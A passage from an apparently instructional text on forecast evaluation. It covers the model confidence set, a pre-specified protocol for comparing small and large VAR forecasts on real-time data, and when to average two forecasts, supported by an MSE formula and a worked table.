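2. Test whether all the remaining models are equally accurate, using a bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive dates for all models at once.
3. If the test rejects, remove the model with the worst average loss relative to its standard error, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when the test no longer rejects.

With a 10 percent significance level, the set of remaining models contains the best one with about 90 percent probability in large samples. If the data are uninformative, almost every model remains. When a small VAR remains alongside a large one, the evidence is too weak to rule out the small VAR, but this does not show that the two are equally good.

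If a model beats an AR for 90 of 120 series, the 120 comparisons are not independent, because most of the series respond to the same recessions. One solution is to average the scaled loss differences across series at each date and test the resulting series. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) does something similar by averaging daily differences within each month before testing.

### A protocol for one target

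A forecaster interested in, say, employment growth over the next year can avoid most of these problems by deciding on the design before seeing any results:

1. **Fix the comparison.** Write down the target, horizon, transformations, measure of accuracy, evaluation period, estimation window and list of models. Choose lags, factors and shrinkage at each forecast date from earlier data only.
2. **Include strong simple models.** These should be a constant-growth or random-walk forecast, an AR with lags chosen by BIC, and a small VAR both with lags chosen by BIC and with mild shrinkage. Give the small and large models the same kind of prior, and make all forecasts either directly or by iteration.
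3. **Use the data available at the time.** The FRED-MD archive allows this from August 1999. Decide in advance which later release counts as the outcome. Tests on earlier years need other archives or revised data, so report them separately.
4. **Report the whole record.** Give the MSE ratios, the test of average accuracy, the running total of loss differences, and the model confidence set for everything tried. Use the Clark–West test only as evidence about whether the extra series contain information.

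A forecaster can measure how much a model benefits from data revisions by running it on both real-time and revised data. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) uses the Diebold–Mariano test to compare each model's real-time errors with its revised-data errors, and to compare the models with each other.

### Choosing or averaging

If the comparison doesn't produce a clear winner, averaging the small and large forecasts is often safer than choosing one. Let $G$ be the average squared gap between the two forecasts. Their simple average has an MSE of

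$$\frac{MSE_1+MSE_2}{2}-\frac{G}{4}.$$

It therefore beats both models whenever their MSEs differ by less than $G/2$. The table applies this formula to Clark and West's published results. For stock returns, the two models are a constant and a constant plus the dividend-price ratio.

| Target and estimation window | Small model | Large model | $G$ | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, rolling | 3.89 | 3.93 | 1.09 | 3.64 |
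| GDP growth, expanding | 3.80 | 3.67 | 1.01 | 3.48 |
| Stock returns, rolling | 18.92 | 19.57 | 0.67 | 19.08 |
| Stock returns, expanding | 18.91 | 19.14 | 0.68 | 18.86 |

For GDP, averaging lowered the MSE by 5 or 6 percent relative to the better of the two models. The factor index contained useful information, and averaging halved its influence on the forecast, much as shrinkage would. For stock returns, the large model added mostly noise, so averaging hardly helped with an expanding window and slightly hurt with a rolling one, though it was still much safer than choosing the large model.

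Eighty quarterly GDP forecasts are limited evidence, but pooled forecasts also beat factor models in Eickmeier and Ziegler's journal article and, for production after 1985, in D'Agostino and colleagues' test. Those pooled forecasts average many models rather than one small and one large, so they support pooling in general more than this particular pair.

Giacomini and White provide a theoretical argument as well. The expected difference in squared errors, given what the forecaster knows today, is

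$$(f_2-f_1)\left(2E[y]-f_1-f_2\right),$$

where $E[y]$ is the expected outcome. If the forecasts differ and neither is predictably better, this can be zero only if $E[y]$ is exactly halfway between them. McCracken considers such a coincidence very unlikely in economic data, so the argument doesn't prove that equal weights are best.

Better weights are hard to estimate, however. Stock and Watson's estimate of the weight on the small VAR, for example, was very imprecise. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default when the two models have similar MSEs or when each has been more accurate at different times. If the running total shows that one model has been steadily less accurate, and the gap in MSE exceeds $G/2$, the forecaster should drop that model or give it much less weight.
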